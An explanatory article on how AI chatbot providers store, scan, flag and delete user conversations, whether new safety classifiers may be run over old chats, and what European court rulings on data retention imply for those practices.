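# How long AI companies should keep conversations, and whether new safety rules may be applied to old ones

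## How AI conversations are stored, scanned and deleted

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on their makers' servers, so the company receives whatever a user types and usually stores it. A conversation log is the stored record of a user's prompts and the model's replies, together with account details and times. The retention period is how long the company keeps that log before deleting or anonymizing it. During that time, programs called classifiers score conversations for signs of danger or rule-breaking, such as fraud or plans for violence, and human reviewers read some of them. Companies mostly set the retention periods themselves. Some last 72 hours, others seven years, and some have no end date.

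People disagree about how long companies should keep conversations and whether a new safety rule may be applied to conversations that took place before it existed. Some want short, strict limits. They argue that a store of everyone's private conversations is itself a danger, and that European judges have struck down laws requiring phone companies to keep everyone's records. Others want longer periods because some threats and some legal claims come to light only after months. On new rules, some people think a company that has learned to recognise a danger should look for it in all the conversations it still has, while others think users should face only the rules in force when they wrote. These views can be held in any combination, so someone may favour short retention and still want the company to search the conversations it keeps.

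### From prompt to deletion

When a signed-in user talks to a chatbot, the conversation appears in the sidebar as a saved chat, which is the only copy most users ever see. ChatGPT keeps saved chats, including archived ones, until the user deletes them, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. Under its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Google deletes chats automatically after 18 months unless the user chooses 3 months, 36 months or no limit. Google also lists uploaded files, the model's "thinking steps", device identifiers and the user's general location among the data it collects. The last two are metadata, meaning data about a communication rather than its content.

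The chat history a user sees can differ from the copy on the company's servers. Microsoft documents this for the workplace version of its Copilot assistant, which copies each prompt and reply into a hidden folder in the employee's mailbox that compliance staff can search. A chat may remain in that folder after it disappears from the app, or stay visible in the app for a while after its retention period ends. Microsoft warns customers not to treat what they see in the app as proof of what the system holds.

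OpenAI also keeps additional copies of some conversations to detect abuse. When outside software sends prompts to a model through OpenAI's programming interface (the API), OpenAI by default keeps the prompts, replies and classifier outputs in an abuse-monitoring log for up to 30 days. It may also keep a copy of ChatGPT's temporary chats, which don't appear in the visible history, for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

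The classifier scores the quarrel with the neighbour for, say, violent threats. A low score normally leads to no further action. A high score makes the log a flagged conversation, meaning one that a classifier or human reviewer has marked as a possible violation or danger, and a person may open it. OpenAI allows authorised staff and contractors to look at consumer content to investigate abuse or a security incident, give support, handle legal matters and, unless the user has opted out, improve its models.

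Google's reviewers also read a subset of chats to grade the quality of Gemini's answers. Google disconnects these chats from the user's account before sending them to outside contractors. This gives people limited protection, because they name themselves and others in what they write. *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, by King, Klyman and colleagues, cites journalists who interviewed contract workers reviewing chats for Meta. The workers said they routinely saw identifying details, and the journalists identified at least one person from transcripts they obtained.

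Another copy of a conversation may be used for training, the process by which a model learns from examples. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* allows the company to keep a de-identified copy, stripped of the details that tie it to a person, in its training pipelines for up to five years if the user consents.

When a user deletes a chat, it disappears from the screen at once. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (2025), the maker of the chatbot Grok, promise to remove it from their servers within 30 days. Backups can extend this period. When a business customer deletes a file from ChatGPT's Library, OpenAI's backups may hold it for up to 30 more days. According to Microsoft, even a workplace policy of deleting chats after one day can take 16 days to finish, because the job that clears the hidden folders needs up to a week for each pass.

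Some things survive the button:

- Google keeps chats that human reviewers have read for up to three years, along with related data such as language, device type and location, even if the user deletes the originals.
- Anthropic keeps flagged chats for up to two years and their classifier scores for up to seven.
- OpenAI and xAI exempt copies that they have already de-identified and separated from the account.
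- Anthropic will not use a deleted chat in future training, but the chat stays in training runs already under way and in models that have already learned from it.
- Feedback has its own schedule. Anthropic keeps it for five years. If a Gemini user who has switched off saved activity sends feedback, Google collects up to the last 24 hours of that user's chats with it, and keeps what its reviewers read for up to three years.
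- A legal hold, a duty to preserve data for a court case, overrides normal deletion, as happened to ChatGPT's deleted chats for part of 2025 under a court order that Lightcap (2025), in *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands*, describes from OpenAI's side.

### Consumer retention periods in late 2026

Microsoft, xAI and Meta, which run three of the six largest consumer services, have different retention terms. Microsoft stored consumer Copilot chats for 18 months by default in the version of the app that preceded its update of 18 August 2026. For the updated app, it promises not to train foundation models on users' chats but gives no retention period. xAI's consumer terms date from May 2025 and provide for deleted conversations to be removed within 30 days. ConductAtlas' *Deleted conversations removed within 30 days*, an entry in a service that tracks companies' terms,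 recorded that clause as still in force in August 2026. Under its policy, which ConductAtlas reproduces, Meta sets no fixed period and keeps information for as long as it needs it. Meta also offers an Incognito Chat, which its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, says leaves no log on its servers, according to Bonifield's *Mark Zuckerberg announces ‘completely private’ encrypted Meta AI chat*.

| Company and date of terms | Ordinary chats | Deleted or temporary chats | Flagged chats | Classifier scores | Chats used for training |
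|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Until the user deletes them | Deleted: gone within 30 days. Temporary: up to 30 days | Longer if security or law requires; no fixed period | — | No separate period; de-identified copies may outlast deletion |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Until the user deletes them | Deleted: gone within 30 days | Up to 2 years | Up to 7 years | Up to 5 years, de-identified |
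| Google, July 2026 | 18 months by default; user may choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit | Temporary: 72 hours | Up to 3 years if a human reviews them | — | Up to 3 years for human-reviewed chats |
| Microsoft, August 2026 | 18 months by default in the older app; no period for the updated one | User may delete at any time | — | — | Updated app: no training of foundation models on chats |
| Meta, August 2026 | As long as Meta needs them | Incognito: no server log, according to Zuckerberg | Longer for safety or legal reasons; no fixed period | — | — |
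| xAI, May 2025 | Until the user deletes them | Deleted or Private Chat: gone within 30 days | Longer for safety, security or legal reasons; no fixed period | — | No separate period; de-identified copies may outlast deletion |

(— = no figure)

Companies often cite a 30-day period, but its meaning depends on the type of chat. For a saved chat, it is the delay between the user deleting the chat and the company erasing it, so ChatGPT sets no time limit on saved chats that the user never deletes. For a temporary chat, it is the total time the company keeps the chat. The terms are vaguest for flagged chats, which matter most for safety. OpenAI, Meta and xAI give a reason for keeping these chats longer but don't specify how long.

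Some of Anthropic's retention periods are older than the 2025 changes that made them well known. In July 2024 Anthropic already kept flagged prompts for up to two years, classifier scores for seven and feedback for ten. The seven-year period applied to scores from all its products, whereas its current consumer terms mention only the scores of flagged chats. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) announced the five-year period for training in August 2025, and it took effect that autumn. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* records that the date was first set for 28 September and then postponed to 8 October.

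Anthropic's help page applies the 30-day retention period to chats that the user deletes and sets no limit for chats that the user keeps. Its earlier announcement was less exact, telling users who refused training that they would continue with the "existing 30-day data retention period". King and colleagues relied on the announcement and gave thirty days as the retention period for users who opt out. The table follows the help page because it is later and more exact. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, pointed out that Anthropic may still process flagged content from users who have opted out.

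In its 2025 change, Anthropic applied the five-year retention period only to new chats and to old ones that the user resumed. A conversation from 2024 stayed under the old terms unless the user had allowed training and reopened it.

Few outside researchers have studied these policies. King and colleagues, whose paper appeared in the proceedings of the 2025 AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), read 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as they stood in May 2025. They sorted the provisions by hand into categories such as collection, retention and training. All six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default, after accounting for a later change by Anthropic. Their comparison of retention practices lists Amazon, Meta and OpenAI as keeping chats indefinitely and the other three as not doing so, but they also write that all six appear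 to keep some chat data indefinitely, mainly for safety investigations or quality checks. Most likely, the comparison covers ordinary chats and the broader statement covers the exceptions. Those exceptions are open-ended. Anthropic reserves the right to keep chats "as necessary to combat violations" of its usage policy, and Google keeps some data longer for security and abuse prevention.

The researchers also found that the rules are scattered, with OpenAI's alone spread across at least six documents. They relied on what companies publish, so they could not confirm whether companies delete conversations on time.

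A company can also abandon its schedule suddenly. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) reports that the coding tool Grok Build was sending xAI, by then renamed SpaceXAI, far more of its users' data than its tasks required. In one test the tool uploaded 5.1 gigabytes for a job that needed 192 kilobytes. Elon Musk, the chief executive, responded by promising to delete all the user data the company had received up to that point.

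### Zero retention for businesses

Business customers can often get a zero-data-retention contract, under which the provider processes a request and keeps neither the prompt nor the reply. OpenAI promises this to eligible API customers in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) and says that its staff cannot review their content. It makes an exception for images that a classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material, which it keeps for manual review and must report by law if the suspicion is confirmed. OpenAI also reserves the right, after written notice, to withdraw zero retention for particular models and customers where it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks.

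On 9 June 2026, under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Anthropic began to hold prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days, even for organisations that had zero-retention arrangements for its other models. It argued that some attacks show up only across many requests. For example, a person trying to get past a model's safeguards may send hundreds of slight variations of one prompt. Each looks minor alone, and a classifier can detect the pattern only if the earlier attempts have been kept.

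Customers objected, especially in regulated industries. Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that the rule led companies including Microsoft to restrict their internal use of the models. Anthropic then announced a substitute, described in its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, that keeps the monitoring data in cloud storage the customer controls. "Drops" is too strong a word, because in November 2026 Anthropic's *Covered Models* still made 30 days the default, with zero retention open to eligible customers for a limited time until the substitute was ready. OpenAI's counterpart, Private Safety Processing, lets automated systems look for patterns across a customer's stored requests and sends OpenAI only the type and severity of an alert. Both designs allow logs to be kept without letting the AI company's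 staff read them, whereas ordinary consumer terms allow both.

### Re-scans and re-reviews

AI companies can re-scan stored conversations, which means running a new or changed classifier over them, including ones that nobody ever flagged. Suppose that in March a company finishes a classifier that detects signs of a planned attack on a school, and runs it over every conversation it holds. A conversation from the previous October, which nobody noticed at the time, now scores high, and a reviewer opens it.

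In a re-review, a company judges already flagged conversations again under a changed standard. Suppose the same company used to make a referral, a report to the police on its own initiative, only when a threat included a time and a place. In March it drops that condition. Its staff go back through the previous year's flagged threats and report three users they had previously only banned. Re-reviews became a public issue after the 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada.

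A re-scan exposes everyone with a stored log to new scrutiny, though most have done nothing to attract it. A re-review covers only people the company has already singled out, and may change what happens to them.

The look-back window is how far into the past a re-scan or re-review reaches, and it can't be longer than the retention period. By Anthropic's figures, a re-review of flagged chats could ordinarily go back two years. For up to five years after that, the company may still hold a chat's score without the chat itself, so a reviewer couldn't check whether the score was right. A re-scan normally can't include a ChatGPT conversation more than 30 days after the user deleted it, but it could include one from 2023 that was never deleted.

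Neither OpenAI's retention page nor Anthropic's includes a rule on look-back windows. Anthropic's 30-day store for its strongest models comes closest to a stated practice, because it exists so that classifiers can examine past requests together, though this need not involve a new rule. Google lists updating safety classifiers as one reason it processes Gemini chats. Old conversations can therefore help build new classifiers, but running those classifiers on old conversations is a separate decision.

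### Three tests from European law

Much of the argument about both questions uses terms from European law, especially the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy statute. The GDPR's storage limitation rule lets a company keep personal data in identifiable form only for as long as its purpose requires, but sets no specific number of days. A company may have good grounds to keep chats for years so that users can reread them, but if it stores them to catch abuse, it has to explain how long that takes. An open-ended policy does not fit the rule well, and ConductAtlas suggests that Meta's case-by-case approach may need checking against it.

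Purpose limitation restricts what a company may do with the data it holds. King and colleagues define it strictly, so that a company may use data only for the purpose for which it collected the data. The GDPR is a little looser and forbids further use for an *incompatible* purpose. If a company saved a chat for the user's convenience and later searched it for grounds to call the police, whether that counts as a new purpose depends partly on what the company declared at the start. Google, for example, already lists the protection of "Google, our users, and the public" among its uses of Gemini data. A company with such a clause can argue that a re-scan serves a purpose it had from the start, and a critic can reply that a purpose so broad would allow any use.

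European courts use the proportionality test to decide whether an interference with a right goes too far. The test has four steps, which can be applied, for example, to a company that keeps every chat for two years to find people planning attacks.

1. **Legitimate aim.** Does the measure pursue a goal that the law accepts? Preventing killings plainly qualifies.
2. **Suitability.** Can the measure actually help? It fails here if old chats contain no signs of planning that a classifier could find.
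3. **Necessity.** Would something less intrusive work as well? The company might keep only flagged chats for two years and delete the rest after a month.
4. **Balance.** Does the gain outweigh the cost? The cost includes the privacy of millions of people who wrote nothing dangerous, and the harm to those whom a classifier wrongly picks out.

A measure has to pass every step. Hardly anyone disputes the aim in cases about stored communications, and European judges have mostly decided these cases on necessity and balance.

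## The case for strict time limits: what European courts have held about keeping data

The argument for early deletion starts from the risks of storing private records. Employees can misuse them, hackers can steal them, a court can order the company to hand them over, and whoever buys the company may get them too. Rules about who may open the records reduce these risks, but a company or a parliament can later relax the rules for existing records. A change of policy can't expose a conversation that the company has fully deleted.

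Privacy groups have argued this way about telephone and internet records for about twenty years. Two of the best known are European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign organisations, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American nonprofit. In 2025 the European Commission asked whether the EU should again make companies keep such records for the police. EFF replied with its *Submission to the European Commission’s Call for Evidence for an Impact Assessment* (2025), and EDRi's *Mass surveillance of telecommunications Document Pool* lists a joint response from civil society groups. *Towards new EU data retention rules* (González Vidal and Mildebrath, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, summarises the objections of EDRi and its allies. These groups argue that the police can already obtain ample data that companies keep for their own purposes, that nobody has shown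 that compulsory storage improves results much, and that less intrusive methods work as well.

The best support for strict time limits comes from court rulings. Two European courts have repeatedly ruled against data storage schemes, including some with short retention periods and careful safeguards. These rulings concern data that states collect or order companies to keep. An AI company that stores chats for its own reasons is in a different legal position, but the courts' reasoning can still be used to assess the practice. In one respect, storing chats is harder to justify, because most of the rulings protect metadata, while a chat log records what the person wrote.

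### Digital Rights Ireland (2014)

In 2006 the EU adopted the Data Retention Directive. It required member states to make telephone and internet companies store traffic and location data for six months to two years, so that the police could request it when investigating serious crime. The data covered who contacted whom, when, for how long, on what device and from where, but not the content of calls or messages.

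The campaign group Digital Rights Ireland challenged the Irish rules, and the government of Carinthia and more than 11,000 individuals challenged the Austrian ones. On 8 April 2014 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, declared the whole directive invalid in *Digital Rights Ireland*.

The judges applied the proportionality test and accepted that fighting serious crime was a legitimate aim. They found that storage was suited to this aim because the records gave investigators extra opportunities to solve crimes, even if some people could avoid it by communicating anonymously, but they held that the directive did not meet the test's necessity requirement.

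Much of the judges' reasoning rests on how revealing metadata is. Taken together, the records could show a person's daily habits, home, movements and social circle. The judges held that storing them interfered with privacy even if nobody looked at them and the person suffered no inconvenience. The interference affected "practically the entire European population". They added that people are likely to feel under constant surveillance when companies keep their data, and others use it, without telling them.

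The Court then listed the limits and safeguards missing from the directive. The directive required companies to store the records of people with not even a remote connection to crime, and made no exception for communications under professional secrecy, such as those with lawyers. It did not limit storage to a period, region or group of people linked to a threat. Police could open the records without prior approval from a court or an independent body. The directive also let companies consider cost when choosing security measures, and did not ensure that they irreversibly destroyed the data when the storage period ended.

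Two of the objections were about time. The six-month minimum applied to every category of data, however useful that category was to investigators. Above the minimum, states could choose any period up to 24 months, and the directive didn't require them to base the choice on objective criteria. The Court objected that the period wasn't tied to a need, but it did not hold that 24 months was too long or that six months would have been acceptable. Anthropic's two-year limit for flagged chats raises the same question, since it covers both a suspected spammer and a suspected murderer.

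Although it condemned the directive, the Court held that the essence of the right to privacy was intact because the authorities could not learn the content of communications. In 2015, in *Schrems*, a case about the transfer of Facebook users' data to the United States, the same court held that a law giving authorities generalised access to content does violate that essence. This distinction is relevant to conversation logs, which are mostly content.

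### Tele2 and Watson (2016)

After *Digital Rights Ireland*, governments could still argue that a national law with better safeguards might be allowed to cover everyone, because the Court had criticised a combination of defects.

The Swedish operator Tele2 read the judgment differently. The day after the ruling, it stopped keeping the records, which Swedish law required it to store for six months, and informed the Swedish authorities. The resulting dispute reached the Court of Justice in Luxembourg, which heard it together with a challenge to a British law that let ministers order companies to keep data for up to twelve months.

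On 21 December 2016 the Court held that EU law forbids states to fight crime through "general and indiscriminate retention", its term for keeping everyone's data with no link to any suspicion or threat. *Recalibrating Data Retention in the EU*, a legal analysis in the journal eucrim, explains that the e-Privacy Directive, the EU's law on electronic communications, makes confidentiality the rule and lets states depart from it only for a closed list of purposes. The Court reasoned that a law covering every user all the time would make the exception the rule.

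The judges said a state may instead order *targeted* retention where objective evidence shows that the data is likely to have at least an indirect link with serious crime. They gave the example of limiting retention to an area where serious crime is likely.

The courts required a justification for accessing data, separate from the one for keeping it. In a criminal case, the police should normally see only the data of people they suspect of involvement in a serious crime. A court or independent body has to approve the request first, except in urgent cases. The authorities also have to tell the person that they have seen the data, as soon as telling them can no longer harm the investigation. Few chatbot users today could expect any similar notice.

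### La Quadrature du Net (2020)

France and Belgium, which both required twelve months' storage, argued that the Court of Justice of the European Union had taken away a tool they needed against terrorism. The Court partly gave way in *La Quadrature du Net and Others v Premier ministre and Others* (2020). It confirmed the ban on general retention for fighting crime but set out which kinds of retention remained lawful, allowing states to require more when the threat is more serious and the data is less revealing.

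| Data that companies may have to keep | Purpose | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's traffic and location data | National security only | A serious threat, genuine and present or foreseeable; binding review by a court or independent body; limited time, renewable while the threat lasts |
| Traffic and location data for certain groups or areas | Serious crime, serious threats to public security, national security | Objective and non-discriminatory criteria; limited time, renewable |
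| Everyone's IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections | The same | Limited time |
| Everyone's civil identity | Crime in general, public security, national security | Clear rules and safeguards; no time limit required |
| Data a company already holds, under an order not to delete it | Serious crime, national security | Judicial review; a specified period |

The Belgian court had asked whether states' duty to protect people, especially children, from violence and abuse could justify keeping everyone's records. The Court accepted that the duty can exist, but held that it cannot justify so serious an interference with nearly the whole population when people's data has no link, even an indirect one, to that aim. AI companies make a similar appeal to the lives they might save, and privacy groups can cite this passage in reply, at least where a state stores the data.

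The same judgment dealt with automated analysis, the closest thing in these rulings to a re-scan. French law allowed the authorities to make providers screen everyone's connection data for patterns that might reveal a terrorist threat. The Court allowed this only while the country faces a serious threat to its national security, and subject to review by a court or independent body. Mildebrath and González Vidal (2026), in *Renewed debate on a future EU data retention framework*, set out the other conditions:

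- The analysis lasts for a limited time, and the authority publishes general information about it.
- The models and criteria exist in advance, rather than changing as the system learns, and are specific, reliable and non-discriminatory.
- The criteria do not rest on sensitive data alone, and the authority re-examines them regularly.
- A person individually checks every positive result.

A chat classifier does not fit the Court's conditions neatly. It learns its criteria from examples, although a company can freeze it before a scan and test it. Companies commonly have a person review each hit in the most serious categories. But an ordinary re-scan would plainly fail the Court's first condition, which requires a threat to the nation itself.

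Neither side was fully satisfied with the judgment. In reactions collected by eucrim, the British group Statewatch wrote that the state's surveillance menu was still extensive but "the buffet has been discontinued". Johannes Caspar, Hamburg's data protection commissioner, complained that the Court had brought an "old zombie" back to life. Juraj Sajfert, a data protection expert, called the ruling a complex victory for law enforcement and a major step backwards.

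France's later use of the national-security exception supports the critics. L. M. Landerer, cited by Mildebrath and González Vidal, accuses the country of exploiting it creatively, because French authorities have continuously affirmed a threat since 1994. If so, an exception meant for emergencies has allowed general retention to continue as normal practice. France's highest administrative and criminal courts have accepted this, but lawyers still disagree about whether it complies with the ruling. For a company, the equivalent would be a retention period that it may extend whenever "safety" requires, with no outsider deciding when the need has ended.

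### SpaceNet (2022)

Germany set much shorter periods, requiring companies to keep telephone and internet connection data for ten weeks and location data for four. Its law also protected the stored data better than earlier schemes had. Two providers, SpaceNet and Telekom Deutschland, challenged it. The German court that referred the case thought these features might be enough to make the law valid, because a smaller amount of data covering a shorter time reveals less about a person.

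The Court of Justice disagreed on 20 September 2022. According to eucrim's *CJEU: German Rules on Data Retention Not in Line with EU Law*, it held that even four or ten weeks of such varied data could produce a profile of someone's private life. It considered the interference serious "irrespective of the length of the retention period", provided the data allowed such a profile.

The courts also rejected the argument that safeguards on access can justify keeping everybody's data. Storage and access are separate interferences, and a state has to justify each. According to SCL's *Court of Justice confirms EU law prevents general and indiscriminate retention* (2022), strict access rules can't limit or remedy the harm that comes from the retention itself. This is the most useful holding for privacy groups, because they can use it to answer the claim that nobody will read the records without good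 reason.

But *SpaceNet* is hard to turn into a number of days. The Court objected that the people covered had no link to the threat. If four weeks of everyone's location data is too much, then cutting the period from two years to one month does not meet that objection. The ruling supports limits on whose data is kept more clearly than limits on how long it is kept. A month's log of every chat, kept in case one of them turns out to be dangerous, is as indiscriminate as the German scheme and contains far more intimate material.

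After the judgment, German ministers disagreed about what to do. Nancy Faeser, the interior minister, wanted IP addresses to be stored to the extent the judgment still allowed. Marco Buschmann, the justice minister, preferred a "quick freeze", in which a judge orders companies to stop deleting particular data once the police suspect a serious crime. The order preserves only data that companies still have, but it can cover everyone near a crime scene without naming a suspect. The police can use the data if their suspicion becomes concrete.

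### The rulings of 2024

The Court of Justice loosened its approach in a case about a French scheme against illegal file sharing. Copyright holders collected the IP addresses of people sharing their works, and a public authority, then called Hadopi, matched the addresses with names to send warnings. The Court's earlier rulings had allowed general retention of IP addresses only in response to a serious threat, and illegally downloading a film does not qualify as one.

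On 30 April 2024, in case C-470/21, the Court allowed IP addresses to be stored even for ordinary offences, provided the storage could not reveal details of private life. The state must require a "watertight" separation between categories of data, so that nobody can combine an IP address with a browsing history. The Court thus judged the seriousness of an interference partly by the technical design of the storage system.

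Mildebrath and González Vidal find that commentators disagree about how far this goes. Some call it a turnaround, some call it a refinement, and others think it binds only in similar cases. M. Maurer and E. Tuchtfeld argue that the Court underestimated the interference and neglected less intrusive alternatives. M. Rojszczak doubts that the separation would stop authorities from combining data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, insisted that the reasoning cannot extend to traffic and location data.

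On 3 September 2026, Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General, gave an opinion on a 2022 Belgian law. Advocates General are independent advisers whose opinions do not bind the Court. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026), Szpunar would allow general retention of all traffic and location data if a watertight separation lasted for the whole retention period. In his view, the Belgian law would still fail because it required no real separation and let providers decide in some circumstances what to keep and whether to extend the period.

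The judges had only begun their deliberations in September. If they follow Szpunar, privacy groups will lose part of their simplest argument, that storing everyone's data is unlawful however well a state protects it. The change would do less to justify storing chats than storing telephone records. Keeping locations separate from call records can hide patterns that appear only when someone combines the two, but a single conversation about an illness or an affair reveals it without any other data.

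The other 2024 ruling tightened the limits on police files. Bulgarian police kept the fingerprints, photographs and DNA of people convicted of intentional crimes until they died. One of them had served a suspended sentence for lying as a witness and obtained legal rehabilitation, but could not get removed from the register. On 30 January 2024, in case C-118/22, the Court of Justice held that a state may not apply such a rule to all convicted people alike. Storage until death may be necessary for some of them, but the police must check periodically whether they still need the data, and the person must have a right to erasure when they don't.

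### The court in Strasbourg

The European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU body, applies the European Convention on Human Rights, and its judgments are the source of several of the EU court's ideas. *Digital Rights Ireland*, for example, repeatedly cites *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008).

That case concerned a boy arrested at 11 for attempted robbery and a man accused of harassing his partner. A court acquitted the boy, and prosecutors dropped the case against the man, but police in England and Wales could still keep the DNA and fingerprints of both indefinitely. All seventeen judges found a violation of the right to private life. They objected to the "blanket and indiscriminate" power, which took no account of the gravity of the offence or the age of the suspect, set no time limit and gave people little chance of having their data removed. The British government produced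 figures on how often the database had matched people to crime scenes. The judges replied that these figures did not show how many convictions had depended on keeping samples from people who had not been convicted.

In *Gaughran v. the United Kingdom* (2020) the Court extended the principle to convicted people. A man in Northern Ireland had pleaded guilty to drink-driving and received a £50 fine and a driving ban. The police kept his DNA profile, fingerprints and photograph indefinitely. The government argued that storing more data prevents more crime. The Court answered that, without a time limit, this argument would justify keeping data on the whole population. It found a violation because the police kept the data regardless of how serious the offence was and offered no real possibility of review.

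*Podchasov v. Russia* (2024) is the closest case to chatbots because it concerned the content of messages. Russian law required messaging services to keep records of communications for a year and the communications themselves for six months, and to give the security services the means to decrypt them. A Telegram user complained to the Court. It found that storing everyone's messages, giving the security services direct access without adequate safeguards, and weakening encryption for all users together violated the right to private life and impaired its very essence.

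In *Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that a state may intercept communications in bulk if independent safeguards apply at every stage, though it found that the British system lacked some of them. The Russian law in *Podchasov* had several serious defects, so that judgment does not settle whether storing content for six months would also have failed if the content had been well protected and rarely accessed.

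### Five recurring tests

The two courts have different founding texts and have dealt with very different data, from phone records to DNA, but their objections overlap a good deal.

| Test | What the judges look for | Measures that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Link to a threat | At least an indirect connection between the people whose data is kept and the danger | EU directive, 6–24 months; Swedish and British laws, 6 and up to 12 months; German law, 4 and 10 weeks |
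| Differentiation by category | Different treatment for different data, people and offences, according to usefulness and gravity | EU directive; British DNA database in *S. and Marper* and *Gaughran* |
| Fixed end | A period based on objective criteria, followed by irreversible destruction | EU directive; British DNA database |
| Periodic review | Regular checks on whether the data is still necessary, and a way for the person to have it erased | British DNA database; Bulgarian police register |
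| Independent control | A court or independent body that can refuse access and check security | EU directive; Russian law on messages |

No judge in these cases named a maximum number of days. The test of a link to a threat determines whether a state may store everyone's data at all. The other four tests mostly apply to data that the state has some reason to hold, and judges have allowed long retention of such data when someone has to keep justifying it. Even the Bulgarian register could keep some people's data until death.

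This reasoning suggests that chats should not all be kept for the same period. Keeping a chat is hardest to justify when it has not been flagged and the user has not asked to keep it. A chat that the user saves to reread is different, because the e-Privacy Directive's rule against storing communications does not apply when the user consents. Flagged conversations have the link that the telephone records lacked, although that link is only as reliable as the classifier that flagged them. They would still need an end date for storage, a review before that date, and a check by someone outside the safety team.

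### The governments' reply

Police forces and many governments think the judges' requirements are unworkable. Europol and Eurojust, the EU's agencies for police and judicial cooperation, warn that companies routinely delete traffic data before investigators ask for it. According to González Vidal and Mildebrath, Estonia calls targeted retention technically impractical, and Slovakia complains that the law puts privacy above the rights of crime victims.

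Governments' objection to targeted storage has some merit, because the police rarely know before a crime whose records they will need. For example, a murder victim may live in a quiet district, and the murderer may have no criminal record. Storing more data about certain areas or groups can also mean treating the people in them as suspects, which is one reason governments raise constitutional concerns. They would rather store data about everyone, vary the storage period by type of data and control access tightly. The Meijers Committee, a group of legal experts, argues that this contradicts the rulings, because safeguards on access do not make up for missing limits on storage.

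In 2023, a French Senate committee doubted the suggestion, made by some people in France, that judges at the Court of Justice do not understand police work. It pointed out that about twenty governments had explained their operational needs to the Court in the most important cases, so the judges had heard the argument and rejected it.

Evidence is the weaker part of the governments' case. Mildebrath and González Vidal report that there are few or no robust figures on how effective compulsory retention is. Researchers working for the Commission asked police forces in 2020 how many cases had depended on the data, but the forces could not supply reliable statistics. Interviews suggested that the data had been indirectly useful in some cases.

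A more favourable study, published in 2026, compared 11 member states between 2000 and 2019 and found that crime fell significantly after a retention law came in. The fall began at least a year later and grew over time. The likely cause was deterrence, since arrests and prosecutions did not seem to explain the fall. If the finding holds up, this is a real benefit, but it depends on people believing they are being watched, which the Court of Justice counts as one of the harms.

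Judges have not insisted on empirical data either. In *Škoberne v. Slovenia* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights had "no doubt" that tracing communications could be of considerable importance to law enforcement, though it admitted that nobody had demonstrated this with empirical data. It still found a violation in a scheme that stored everyone's telecommunications data for fourteen months.

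The age of the data that investigators request is more useful for choosing a period. The Commission's 2011 review of the old directive found that about 70 per cent of the requested data was no more than three months old when the police first asked for it, and about 90 per cent was no more than six months old. The 2020 study found that police most often asked for data up to a year old in countries with compulsory storage, and for data between three and six months old elsewhere. Part of that difference may reflect what was available, because investigators don't ask for records they know are gone.

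These figures favour keeping data for months rather than years, with exceptions for crimes that surface late, which some police forces say include fraud, cybercrime and child sexual abuse. They do not support a rule like Italy's, which in practice allows traffic data to be stored for 72 months for use in organised crime and terrorism cases. The figures also do not transfer directly to AI companies, because a detective requests records after learning of a crime, whereas a company scanning chats is often trying to find a danger that no one has reported.

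### The planned EU retention law

The EU has had no common retention law since 2014. National rules range from no retention to several years. In 2023 the Commission set up a group of experts on police access to data, most of whom concluded that the EU needs common rules for storing metadata. The Commission consulted the public between May and September 2025. It planned to finish an impact assessment in the first quarter of 2026 and said a proposal could follow by the end of June.

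By the middle of the year the Commission had published neither. González Vidal and Mildebrath thought the prospects had become less certain because at least one influential member state had reservations. A law would still need the European Parliament and the national governments to agree, so the EU is ending 2026 without one.

Most governments still favour a law. According to a paper from the presidency of the Council of the European Union, where the governments meet, most wanted to stay within the limits set by the Court of Justice, while some wanted to reassess what is necessary and proportionate as technology and crime change. Most also support keeping data for around one year, and no less than six months. Many would extend the duty to internet-based services such as messaging apps. Germany is preparing its own law, which would require internet providers to keep IP addresses for three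 months.

EDRi opposes the plan and wants the Commission to take legal action against states whose existing laws conflict with the rulings. The European Data Protection Board supports common rules but warns that a duty on every company that handles data could amount to mass surveillance. The plan concerns metadata, so even its broadest version would not by itself require an AI company to keep what users write.

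### Theft and sale

Lawyers disagree about whether storing records harms people even if nobody opens them. The harm is easier to see when somebody steals or sells the records. In 2014, the Court of Justice cited the volume and sensitivity of the stored data and the risk of unlawful access as reasons to demand stricter security.

Records of private conversations can be stolen and used for extortion, as happened at Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy company. In 2020 an extortionist who had obtained therapists' notes on about 33,000 people threatened to publish them unless the company paid, and then demanded money from individual patients too. Some of the records were about treatment that had ended years before. Many people now tell chatbots the kind of thing they would tell a therapist.

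AI companies have also exposed users' data. In January 2025, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats. DeepSeek secured it after Wiz contacted the company.

A shorter retention period limits how much data can be lost, though it would not have prevented either failure. If a company deletes chats after 30 days, an intruder who gets in for one day can copy a month of a user's chats rather than everything since the account began. The benefit is smaller against an intruder who stays unnoticed and copies new chats as they arrive. Deletion would also annoy the many users who value their old conversations.

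A company's stored chats can pass to someone else through bankruptcy as well as theft. Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, often as friends or romantic partners, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, and a buyer might want its users' conversations. TechSpot (2026), in *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*, reported that the officials who enforce consumer law in most American states objected to the sale.

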